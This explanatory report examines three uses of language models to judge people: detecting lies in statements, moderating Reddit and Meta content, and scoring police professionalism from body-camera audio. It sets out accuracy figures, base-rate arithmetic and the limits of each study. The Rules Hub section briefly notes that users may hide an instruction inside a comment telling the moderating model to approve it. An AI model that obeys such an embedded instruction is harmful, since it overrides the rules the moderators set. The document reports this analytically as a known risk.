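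### Giving the models a theory of lying

A model might judge honesty better if it knew what researchers have learned about lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine tested this in August 2026 with seven theories and four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models received only the text of 700 statements, which came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game.

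Each model judged every statement twice under each theory, once with a summary of the theory's main principles and once with that summary plus six passages from the theory's main publications. Software selected the six passages most relevant to each statement. That makes 700 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 39,200 judgments.

Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the extra passages made no difference. Every prompt included at least a summary of a theory, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the models would have been without any theory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most truth-biased.

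Accuracy varied modestly with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements the models judged true varied much more. It was 88.1% with truth-default theory and 32.2% with the "verifiability approach", the theory that honest people offer details someone could check.

About half the statements were lies. Under truth-default theory, the models called so few statements lies that they could have caught at most about 24% of the lies, even if every accusation was right. Under the verifiability approach, they called so many statements lies that they must have been wrong about at least 36% of the honest ones. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to use when they had no useful evidence. An employer who adds advice on spotting liars to a judge model's instructions may therefore change how many people it accuses without making the accusations more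 accurate.

Results on some individual sets of statements look much better or much worse. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. But the researchers used every available interview, fewer than 200 in all, so truths and lies may not have been evenly balanced. If most of the students were honest, a model would score well by believing nearly everyone and badly by believing few people, regardless of how well it could detect lies.

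*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) offers another reason for such swings. When people judge honesty from demeanour, their accuracy depends on whether the speakers happen to look as honest as they are. Almost any judge will do poorly on a group with several nervous truth-tellers and relaxed liars.

### Whether the text contains any signs of lying

These failures could mean that the models miss signs of deception that a better model would find. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) consider the more basic problem that the text may contain no such signs.

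Following the usual definition of a lie, they count a statement as deceptive if the writer doesn't believe it, even if it is true. If Keller wrote that she had sent the figures but believed she never had, she would be lying even if her outbox showed that she had sent them.

The researchers asked people to write arguments for given statements and to report their own beliefs. They counted an argument as deceptive when it contradicted the writer's belief. Because writing an argument can change the writer's mind, the second and third of the three collections recorded beliefs before and after the task. One of these was in English, and the other, like the first collection, was in German.

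The researchers then tested the usual verbal signs of lying, such as fewer words, fewer first-person pronouns and less sensory detail. None had a meaningful correlation with deception in any of the three collections. In older English collections, some signs correlated weakly with deception, but the useful ones differed between collections. Software that did well on the older collections performed near chance on the new ones.

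Language models were also near chance and judged most of the arguments honest. Larger models had the same truth bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning turned it into a lie bias, so here too a change in the instructions reversed the direction of the errors. The models' explanations often treated factual correctness or personal opinion as a sign of honesty.

The study makes it doubtful that lying has a general style that a model could learn from one kind of text and recognise in another. It can't show that every written lie is undetectable, because the writers were arguing for assigned positions rather than lying about their own conduct, and they had little to lose and no past event to invent.

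Relying on such a style could also be unfair to people who speak in a second language. Velutharambath and colleagues cite work by Dando, Taylor and Sandham showing that these speakers may give simpler and less detailed accounts, which resemble lies even when they are true. If Keller's colleague were writing in a second language, a model that treated detail as a sign of honesty might count the short sentences as evidence of lying.

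### Newer models and higher scores

A more recent model has produced similar results with video. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on three sets of recordings. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to describe faces and voices, reason about them and give a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Recordings | Gemini 3 Pro | Specially trained model | Same design, trained only on the other two sets |
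|---|---|---|---|
| Game show | 62.1 | 70.1 | 58.4 |
| Laboratory task | 53.4 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Miami University recordings | 51.9 | 60.6 | 56.4 |

The Miami recordings contain equal numbers of truths and lies about other people, so 51.9% accuracy is close to chance. On the game show, answering "lie" every time would have scored about 54%. Special training helped, but much of the gain disappeared on an unfamiliar kind of recording, and an employer's interviews would be unfamiliar too.

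Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may do better, but greater capability will help little if the statement contains little evidence of lying.

Many studies have reported much higher accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 programs that classified written or transcribed statements, and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Most of these programs were trained on labelled truths and lies, whereas Gemini and the other chatbots usually received only instructions. Prompted language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods in this review. Its literature search ended in March 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

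Some of the higher scores probably have little to do with detecting lies. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program could separate the two by learning how the workers wrote. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In some of the others, the "lies" were statements that human raters had found unconvincing, and a program can match those labels without detecting any lies.

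Only 24% of the programs were tested on an independent set of statements. Accuracy on those sets was 4.7 percentage points lower on average, and in some studies it fell to chance level when the subject changed, for example from opinions to plans.

Results can vary widely on the same court testimony. Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe earlier tests in which language models scored nearly 80% on a widely used set of trial recordings. The set has only 121 videos, and its labels come from verdicts and other evidence in the cases, so if a court made a mistake, the label would be wrong too. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 53% on the same recordings for Qwen3-Omni, an open model that handles sound and video. Training the model on this set and another raised its score to 69%.

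A model can have high overall accuracy even if it detects no lies. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), which used recordings of social games, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest overall accuracy, 76.4%, but scored zero on false statements. Many statements in the games were neither true nor false claims, and a model could do well by handling those correctly. An employer considering a lie detector should therefore ask for separate accuracy figures for truths and lies.

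### When lies are rare

When nearly everyone is honest, a system that detects lies better than chance can still make mostly false accusations. Suppose a company checks 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies. Its system correctly classifies 60% of the lies and 60% of the true statements, which is better than most results for prompted models. It would flag 30 lies and 380 true statements, so about 93% of its accusations would be false.

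The system flags 60% of the 50 lies, which is 30. It also flags 40% of the 950 honest statements, which is 380. Of the 410 accusations, 30 are right:

30 / (30 + 380) ≈ 7%.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, again with 50 lies in 1,000 statements. The 74.4% in the fourth row is the average from Loconte and colleagues, assuming it applies equally to truths and lies.

| Judge | Right about truths | Right about lies | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Accusations that are right |
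|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 61% | 47% | 24 | 371 | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one interrogation experiment | 19.5% | 85.8% | 43 | 765 | 5% |
| The company's system | 60% | 60% | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| Average trained program | 74.4% | 74.4% | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| Hypothetical excellent system | 95% | 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% |

Accusing people at random would be right 5% of the time. Gemini's accusations after interrogation are barely more accurate, although it catches 43 of the 50 lies. A system would need to judge about 95% of both truths and lies correctly for even half its accusations to be right.

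The result depends heavily on the share of lies. If 40% of the statements were false, perhaps because the company questioned only people it already had reason to suspect, the 60% system would flag 240 lies and 240 truths, so half of its flags would be correct. The improvement would come from the evidence that made the company suspicious. The company would also rarely know the true share of lies.

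If a system falsely accuses honest people in 40% of checks and its errors are independent, an honest employee checked ten times has a 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4% chance of at least one false accusation. If the system misreads the employee's style, it may make the same false accusation every time. A manager could easily mistake either result for a pattern of dishonesty.

Filtering the accusations by stated confidence may not help, since models are often just as confident when they are wrong. The company could minimise errors by believing everyone, which would be right 95% of the time but would catch no lies. Loconte and colleagues found that when 90% of the statements belonged to one class, trained programs had an average accuracy of about 84%, while always choosing the larger class would have scored 90%.

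Loconte and colleagues still consider software the best available method for judging statements by their wording, because unaided people do little better than chance. That is a fair reason to prefer software to a manager's gut feeling about who is lying, but a weaker reason to check everyone's statements automatically. A manager who doubts someone can look for evidence and will probably question only a few people, while a program can flag hundreds of people as liars in an afternoon.

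Having a person review the accusations may not help much. Monaro (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, reports that people who worked with a lie-detection model's predictions either made the results worse or failed to improve them. They overrode the model more often when it was confident, especially if it predicted a lie. In a workplace where most statements are honest, this reluctance to accuse could prevent many false accusations. But reviewers would also be reluctant to accept correct accusations, and would have no better way to tell them from false ones.

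### Judging with the facts available

Bian and colleagues come closer to testing what facts add. They collected 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from games in which players hide their roles. They sorted the speakers' behaviour into six types, including full disclosure, fabrication, evasion and selective withholding (telling part of the truth but deliberately leaving out something important).

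A system built on GPT models labelled the clips. It used the whole recording and an independent source for the truth, such as the screenplay or the players' secret roles, to work out what had happened, what the speaker knew and what an honest answer would have included. Two graduate students labelled 100 clips using the same evidence. They agreed with the system 86% of the time and with each other 83% of the time. A version of the system built on Claude agreed with the GPT version on 89% of labels.

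Other models then tried to label the clips without that evidence. The best untrained one scored 0.24 on a measure that averages performance over the six types, where 1 is perfect. These were mostly small open models, and no people attempted the task from the clips alone, so the gap doesn't show precisely how much the evidence helps. But some clips don't contain the answer. In one, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky says, "I have something to sell," and only the wider story reveals that she is hiding what it is.

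Withholding matters in Keller's case because the colleague's original complaint could mislead by leaving out the calls, even if every sentence in it was true. Withholding was also hard for the models to recognise, and Qwen3-Omni identified only 16% of cases after training on the clips. The study groups withholding with behaviour "consistent" with truthful communication, because the speaker states nothing false. A model asked only to choose between truth and lie could therefore clear the colleague.

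Bian and colleagues warn against treating a model's output as a definitive judgment of anyone's honesty or character. Their labelling system also had an advantage that an employer lacks, because a screenplay can establish what a character knows and intends. Keller's manager has a phone log, which could prove that the two calls took place but not what the colleague promised in them.

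## Forum moderation by language model on Reddit

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 forums, called subreddits, and volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules in each one. They often have very little time and only a comment and a list of rules to go on. In August 2026 the company began offering more moderators Rules Hub, a tool in which a language model judges whether a post or comment breaks a rule.

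### Rules Hub

Reddit's older tool, Automod, looks for words, phrases or patterns that moderators have listed, regardless of how they are used in a sentence. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, describe a comment that Automod removed because "entrenched" contains "tren", a string that one forum used to enforce a ban on transgender topics. In another case, a filter for hateful words removed a user's remark about scrolling through comments "like an idiot".

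Rules Hub works from the rule instead of a word list. A language model judges whether a post violates the "intent" of the rule, according to Horne (2026) in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, which draws on a report in The Verge. Moderators still write the rules. They also choose which rules the software enforces and what happens to a post that triggers one, according to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*. The software can send the post to the moderators' queue, filter it or remove it. Filtering presumably works as it does in Automod, where it hides a post until a moderator has reviewed it. Depending on the setting, a mistaken judgment might therefore have no effect on the user, delay the post by a few hours or remove it.

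The queue protects users only if moderators are willing to overrule the model. *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a finding by Wharton researchers that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. Moderators who know their forum well may accept them less often.

Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and afterwards they can read the system's reasons for acting in its logs. Testing is sensible, but a clean result on a small sample proves little. If a rule wrongly removes 3% of acceptable posts, moderators who test it on 100 acceptable posts have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At that error rate, a forum with 2,000 acceptable comments a day would lose about 60 of them.

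Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. It then released the tool to newly created subreddits and plans a wider release later in 2026. Starting the release with new subreddits limits the risk to established ones, but new subreddits have few or no old posts on which to test a rule.

Reddit acknowledges that Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web reports that the plan covers only Automod's enforcement functions, and that Reddit has promised not to change current enforcement until moderators have helped test and prove the replacements.

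Some moderators remain doubtful about Rules Hub. A newsletter item by Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who called Automod "load bearing" and found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. A Reddit vice-president conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but said the goal was still to move forums to Rules Hub. One moderator's count is weak evidence about 700 communities, but it is believable because many forum rules depend on more than the post. A limit on self-promotion, for example, depends on the user's other posts.

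### Five years of moderation logs

Moderators often disagree with one another, which limits how closely any tool could match them. Alipour and colleagues measured this disagreement in 24 subreddits that voluntarily published their moderation logs. The logs covered five years and contained 4,272,178 approvals and removals, 44% of them by bots.

The bots in the logs, including Automod, were not language models like the one in Rules Hub. The researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to keep language models from affecting the results. The mistakes of these earlier programs therefore do not show how often Rules Hub makes mistakes.

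The study treats a comment and every decision about it as one case. A case is disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases contained 13.54% of all actions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In 93% of those, the bot removed the comment and a person restored it.

The 93% figure covers only disputed cases, and a bot's removal counts as disputed only if an approval contradicts it. The share of all bot actions that people reversed must therefore be far lower. If a typical dispute contains one bot action and one human action, the study's totals imply a share of roughly 7% to 13%.

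That range is wide because two of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Bots supposedly started more than 87% of the disputes, but disputes involving any bot contain only 46% of the disputed actions. Both figures can be right only if disputes between people had, on average, about 14 times as many actions as disputes involving a bot, which seems very unlikely. People clearly restored a great many comments that bots had removed, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

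Counting reversals also misses errors nobody noticed. When Automod removed comments for words like "idiot" in political subreddits, moderators rarely objected. They may have wanted a strict filter or simply not checked the removals.

Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have an interpretable reason in the logs. Among comments removed or approved individually, trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one forum descend on another) were also more common among the disputed cases. Moderators seldom disagreed about format, such as a minimum length for comments. Rules Hub judges the intent of a rule, but identifying trolling requires judging the user's intent, which a clearer rule doesn't reveal.

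When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the other. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. It might equally mean that senior moderators prevail regardless of who is right. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats the last action in each case as the correct one.

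### Six models and 24,000 old cases

In a separate test, the researchers asked six language models to decide 24,000 of these cases. They took 1,000 from each subreddit, half disputed and half undisputed, with equal numbers of final approvals and removals in each half. For each case, the models received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and answered "approve" or "remove".

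The score is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 averages the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. If both outcomes are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and approving everything scores 0.33. Random guessing scores a little lower if one outcome dominates.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved |
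|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The models did about as well as guessing, or worse, on disputes between people. They also scored poorly on undisputed decisions, at 0.58 to 0.61 when only people had handled the comment and 0.38 to 0.51 when a bot was involved. On the undisputed decisions by people, Llama 3.1 8B did as well as models many times its size, which suggests the models lacked information more than ability. They saw each comment without the conversation around it. According to Alipour and colleagues, nearly 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test included many of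 these, no model could have worked out from a harmless comment that moderators had removed everything around it.

The researchers also estimated how much each comment's text revealed about the final decision. They trained a smaller classifier on the comments and calculated

PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision),

where the first probability comes from the classifier after it reads the comment, and the second is simply how common that decision is. A positive score means that the text points towards the decision the moderators reached, and a negative score means that it points away. One comment began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and ended up removed. Its score was −2.41. If half of all comments end in removal, the classifier had given removal a probability of only about 9%.

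Disputes between people scored lower than undisputed human decisions, so their text was less informative. Disputes involving a bot scored higher. This is fairly encouraging for Rules Hub, because it should be easier for a language model to avoid a keyword filter's mistakes than to resolve a disagreement between two moderators.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes between human moderators are intrinsically hard and that better models may not help much. PVI can't establish that the disputes are intrinsically hard, because it measures only how hard a comment was for one classifier that read nothing else. A model with the whole thread might classify some of these cases easily. Some difficulty would remain, because when one moderator approves a comment and another removes it, any answer contradicts one of them. Across all the disputed cases, Llama 3.3 70B had about a 53% chance of matching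 a given moderator's action, and in most communities the figure was between 46% and 60%.

The wording of the instructions made some difference too. Across 11 versions, the standard deviation of the score was about 0.07 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.03 for Qwen3 32B.

All six models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, and the test didn't include Rules Hub. The subreddits were mostly political or controversial, so calmer forums may produce fewer disputes. Kumar and colleagues, whom the study cites, had earlier found that models given a subreddit's rules could detect violations with high accuracy. The two results may be compatible if the violations in the earlier work were more obvious.

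### Whether written rules can replace discussion

Rules Hub uses "policy-as-prompt" moderation, in which an organisation writes its policy in ordinary language and gives it to a general-purpose model as an instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair of models described earlier, works on a similar principle. The approach is attractive largely because moderators can change how the software behaves by editing a sentence.

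*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the convenience of giving a forum's rules to a language model is misleading. Each rule is only one layer in a "prompt stack". The company that built the model has its own instructions, which take priority, and any business that offers the model to others may add more. A moderator who writes "remove all medical advice" is therefore adding a request to a hierarchy of instructions that someone else controls. Users can also try to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding in a comment an instruction to approve it.

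A major objection to moderation by language model would apply even if the model followed instructions perfectly. Besides applying rules, volunteer moderators argue about borderline cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as the community changes. This work teaches them what the community will tolerate. If a model takes over the routine decisions, they may gradually lose the knowledge they need to write good rules or notice when the model is wrong.

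Moderators may change a forum's rules to suit the model. Suppose the rule is "be civil" and the model keeps missing cruel sarcasm. If the moderators change the rule to "no sarcasm", the model can enforce it well, but the forum loses harmless jokes that nobody in the community wanted to ban. Moderators might also keep the model's exact instructions secret to make them harder to evade, which would leave users guessing which rule they had broken.

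Neumann and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, and the moderation logs only partly support it. About six in seven logged actions were undisputed, and most disputes seem to have been a person undoing a bot's mistake, with no sign of deliberation. The logs leave out private discussions between moderators, so they understate how much moderators deliberate. Even so, probably few comments need a debate. The argument is much more persuasive about the minority of comments that divide moderators, and about who should write and revise the rules.

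A forum could let the model handle format rules and obvious abuse and send ambiguous comments to several moderators, or to the most experienced ones, as Alipour and colleagues suggest. But ambiguous comments are hard to identify. The hate-speech tests showed that a model's stated confidence is often unreliable, and if the forum uses it to choose which comments to send, moderators won't see those the model has confidently misjudged.

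Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. Sending posts to the queue in Rules Hub meets that condition, but automatic removal meets it only if a moderator regularly reads the logs and takes responsibility for the removals recorded there.

### The case for handing work to a model

Reddit's moderators are unpaid, and many burn out. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that the moderators' labour is worth at least $3.4 million a year. Deleting obvious insults leaves moderators less time for the hard cases that supposedly require a human.

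Speed also matters, because if someone posts a threat at midnight and the moderators wake up at seven, most of the harm may already have happened. 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) reports that Reddit's site-wide systems intercept about 25,000 posts and comments a day and act almost instantly on hate and violence, faster than any group of volunteers could. Those systems are separate from Rules Hub, and the number of interceptions doesn't show how many were correct.

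Human moderators are inconsistent too. Their disputes suggest that whether a comment stays up can depend on who is on duty. A model that interprets a rule the same way for everyone would remove this inconsistency, but any mistake in its interpretation would also apply to everyone.

Newcomers might benefit the most from moderation by language model. Many subreddits automatically reject posts from accounts that are too new or have too little "karma", the score that users earn from other people's votes. Reddit describes these thresholds as "invisible barriers", and they judge people crudely, because the software rejects a post regardless of its content. A model that reads the post could be fairer, even if it makes mistakes. But Scott points out that the same barriers keep out spammers and people who have opened a new account to dodge a ban.

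Some of Reddit's other tools check drafts automatically before they are posted, when mistakes do less damage because a user who gets a wrong warning only spends a minute rewording a sentence. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes Post Guidance, which can check the links in a draft and warn the user before a post that breaks a rule goes live. 9to5Mac's *Your Reddit posts will now be less likely to break the rules* covers a test in which users ask an AI to check a draft before they submit it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has called some forum rules "sometimes strict and sometimes esoteric" (9to5Mac), and sees early warnings as a way to help new users without adding to the moderators' work.

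PiunikaWeb also reports that Reddit now suggests removal reasons to moderators. The older logs contain an interpretable reason for only about 16% of comments, so many more users could learn what they did wrong. But a busy moderator who removes a comment on instinct and accepts the first suggestion may give the user a reason that played no part in the decision.

### Meta's wider use of AI moderation

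Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is automating moderation on a much larger scale and without volunteer moderators who can switch a rule off. It had long used AI to find violations, and in March 2026 it announced that it was changing its approach with "more advanced AI systems". In May it cut 8,000 jobs, including some on teams handling abuse and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

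*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays an Axios report that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The 90% target seems to apply to review work, not to staff as the title states. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year.

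On 25 November, The Guardian published the concerns of several unnamed Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed acceptable posts. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports one employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes at greater scale. Another employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could fix a mistake, even for people who knew someone there.

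Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. It also said that users can appeal (statement quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong. If the 13% reduction is in mistakes per decision, the new systems get 8.7% wrong, a modest improvement. The total number of mistakes would still rise if the systems made over 15% more decisions than people had, since 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15. Results in particular languages, where the employees saw problems, can also be worse than the average. A lower error rate also does little to help a user whose appeal is never read by someone competent.

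The evidence on each side is limited. Meta is reporting its own tests, and a handful of employees may have seen an unrepresentative share of the failures, particularly during layoffs. Even APC, which opposes the cuts, acknowledges that Meta's human moderation was chronically understaffed, enforced rules inconsistently and handled appeals slowly. Heer also cites the writer Charles Arthur, who says that moderating the worst material traumatises the people who do it.

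### From a removed comment to a banned user

Most of the decisions discussed so far concern a single comment, but the stakes rise when a forum counts removals against the commenter. 9to5Mac notes that Reddit users who repeatedly post prohibited material can quickly be banned. Human rights advocates have recorded a rapid rise in wrongly blocked accounts at Meta, according to the Ukrainian site ipress.ua's *"Це справжній хаос". Працівники Meta занепокоєні переходом до модерації контенту*, which summarises the Guardian report. People whose accounts are wrongly blocked can lose their contacts, their audience and the means to complain.

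When a forum bans people whose comments are repeatedly removed, even a low error rate per comment can lead to many wrongful bans, especially among the most active members. Suppose a forum bans anyone with three removals in a month, and its model wrongly removes 1% of acceptable comments. If the errors are independent, someone who writes 20 acceptable comments in a month has about a 0.1% chance of being banned, compared with 32% for someone who writes 200.

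A model that misreads someone's dialect or style will do so repeatedly, so in practice its errors won't be independent. Measuring the share of a user's comments removed, instead of the number, would be fairer to active users but wouldn't correct for these repeated errors.

A model could also summarise a user's history for a moderator who is considering a ban. This would save time, and a fair summary might help a user whose one bad comment followed years of good ones. But removals are an unreliable record of conduct. Some apply to whole threads, some enforce a rule that exists in only one subreddit, and some are mistakes that nobody reversed. A summary such as "12 removals for hostility" doesn't show how many of the 12 were removals of these kinds.

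Such a summary could also influence the next judgment, as unsupported claims of past misconduct did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. A model given a summary of 12 earlier removals might judge an ambiguous joke hostile and remove it, and the next summary would list 13. If the first few removals were mistakes, they would make later removals more likely.

Appeals can interrupt this process, and EU rules require many platforms to offer them. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026, York and McSherry had accepted in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it would not be temporary. To protect a user from an undeserved ban, a forum that restores a comment on appeal also has to delete the strike, correct any summary that mentions it and reconsider later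 decisions that relied on it.

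## Police body cameras: scoring officers' professionalism

Most American police officers now wear body cameras, so their departments have recordings of much of what they say to the public. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that departments, communities and prosecutors can often review less than 5% of the footage. The footage they review isn't a fair sample of the whole. Ian Adams, a former police officer who studies policing at the University of South Carolina, explained in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, a podcast episode from early 2026, that a busy sergeant who has to review five videos a week will probably not pick the six-hour standoff.

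Truleo, a Chicago company, sells software that goes through all the audio a department gives it and rates how professionally each officer spoke. Researchers have published results from randomised trials of the software in four police agencies.

### From a recording to a score

Truleo's software transcribes the audio from a body camera, then identifies features of what the officer and the civilian said. The next day, the officer can open a dashboard and see what amounts to a grade. According to Adams, the software rates plenty of explanation as highly professional, gives threats, profanity and insults a low grade, and places routine police talk in between. In NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*, from September 2024, Adams says more specifically that officers get credit for professionalism when they use more than 25 words to explain something.

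It is unclear how much of this work a language model does, and this has probably changed over time. Before Aurora, Colorado, adopted the software in 2023, The Denver Post's *Aurora police to use AI to review body camera footage* described a system that looked for keywords and interpreted the meaning of what officers said. Adams describes the method as machine learning and natural language processing, which could mean older text classifiers, language models or both. By September 2024 the software was also writing summaries. The police chief of Alameda, California, read one to a reporter, according to which an officer had quickly explained the reason for a stop. The summary looks like the work of a language model, but a different program may have set the score. The trials therefore tested one commercial product at a particular time, and a 2026 chatbot might give different results for the same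 transcripts.

Truleo claims in a press release, *Recognizing Police Professionalism*, that converting video to text before analysis reduces bias. The conversion removes the officer's appearance and voice, but dialect remains in the transcript. In Törnberg's audit of 19 language models, dialect alone had a very large effect on ratings of professional tone. A department would have to test whether Truleo's scores have the same problem. A transcript also doesn't show whether an officer said "step out of the car" calmly or shouted it.

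Transcripts can include speech that has nothing to do with the officer. Police in Heber, Utah, tried Draft One, a product from the equipment maker Axon that uses an OpenAI model to draft reports from body-camera transcripts. During one call, the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the draft described the officer turning into a frog. Adams blames the officer, who apparently submitted the draft without editing it. That error was easy to spot, but if a scoring system mistook a television character's swearing for the officer's, the only visible sign might be a slightly lower grade.

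### Aurora and Richland County

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, report two trials with plans registered in advance, one in the Aurora Police Department and the other in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work as usual, to see their own feedback, or to receive it through a supervisor.

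| | Aurora | Richland County |
|---|---|---|
| Officers or deputies | 220 | 180 |
| Outside oversight | Consent decree (a legal agreement requiring supervised reform) | None |
| Main result | 57% fewer incidents of unprofessional language | About 80% more highly professional behaviour |

The Aurora figures come from The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, which describes an executive summary covering July to December 2023. Unprofessional language meant profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate remarks. The figure of 180 deputies comes from a promotional page by Stirm Group, which puts the Richland increase at 82%. Adams reports a similar increase in explanatory language, of up to about 80%. According to a summary quoted by NHPR, highly professional behaviour "nearly doubled" among deputies who could interact with the system.

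These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common the behaviour was to begin with. A 57% drop would spare 57 people per 1,000 encounters if officers had been using unprofessional language in 100 of them, but only about six if they had been using it in 10. The groups were also fairly small (about 73 officers each in Aurora and 60 in Richland, if the three groups were equal), so a few officers who swore constantly could have greatly affected the average.

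The software also had to score officers in the control group, so the trials measure the effect of showing the scores to officers or their supervisors. They don't measure whether officers behave differently because software is listening. Officers in different groups may also have shared tips about the scoring, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

Adams told Asher that the results showed consistent improvement across the two agencies. The published abstract's description, "mixed but positive", is more accurate, because each agency improved mainly on a different measure. Adams, McLean and Alpert suggest that the agencies' circumstances shaped the results. A department under a consent decree might well concentrate on stopping bad behaviour. But the trials included only one department with a decree and one without, and the two surely differed in other ways. Richland's deputies may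 simply have used too little unprofessional language for the software to reduce it much.

The effects also depended on how officers received feedback. Explanatory language increased more when officers saw their own scores. Unprofessional language fell more when a supervisor gave the feedback, perhaps because officers find a supervisor harder to ignore than a dashboard.

### Force and complaints in Arizona

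White's team tested Truleo in two smaller departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. The researchers randomly assigned just under 100 officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* compares the two groups on Truleo's professionalism ratings and on use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, although those results were sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons.

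Correcting for multiple comparisons matters here because six measures in two departments make at least 12 comparisons. If Truleo had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. There were also so few officers that one or two who often used force could have made a large difference to the results.

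The reduction in force is still the most valuable result from any of the trials, because an officer can't reduce how often they use force by adding words to an explanation. Officers usually report their own use of force, so the measure has weaknesses, but those weaknesses are unrelated to Truleo's formula. Complaints would also be useful, since they come from people who have probably never heard of the scoring. The study's abstract lists no effect on complaints among its findings. Complaints are probably too rare for a six-month trial of this size to detect anything but a very large change.

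The researchers also suggest a Bayesian analysis, which means estimating how likely it is that the software helped instead of only checking whether a result passes a fixed threshold. This is sensible for a small trial, but the estimate still rests on the same few officers. The wider project also includes the Arizona Department of Public Safety, a much larger agency, whose results could be more conclusive.

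Alameda's police also reported a drop in use of force after they adopted Truleo, according to Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023). A drop in one department could have many other causes, so the Arizona trial is better evidence even though its results are mixed.

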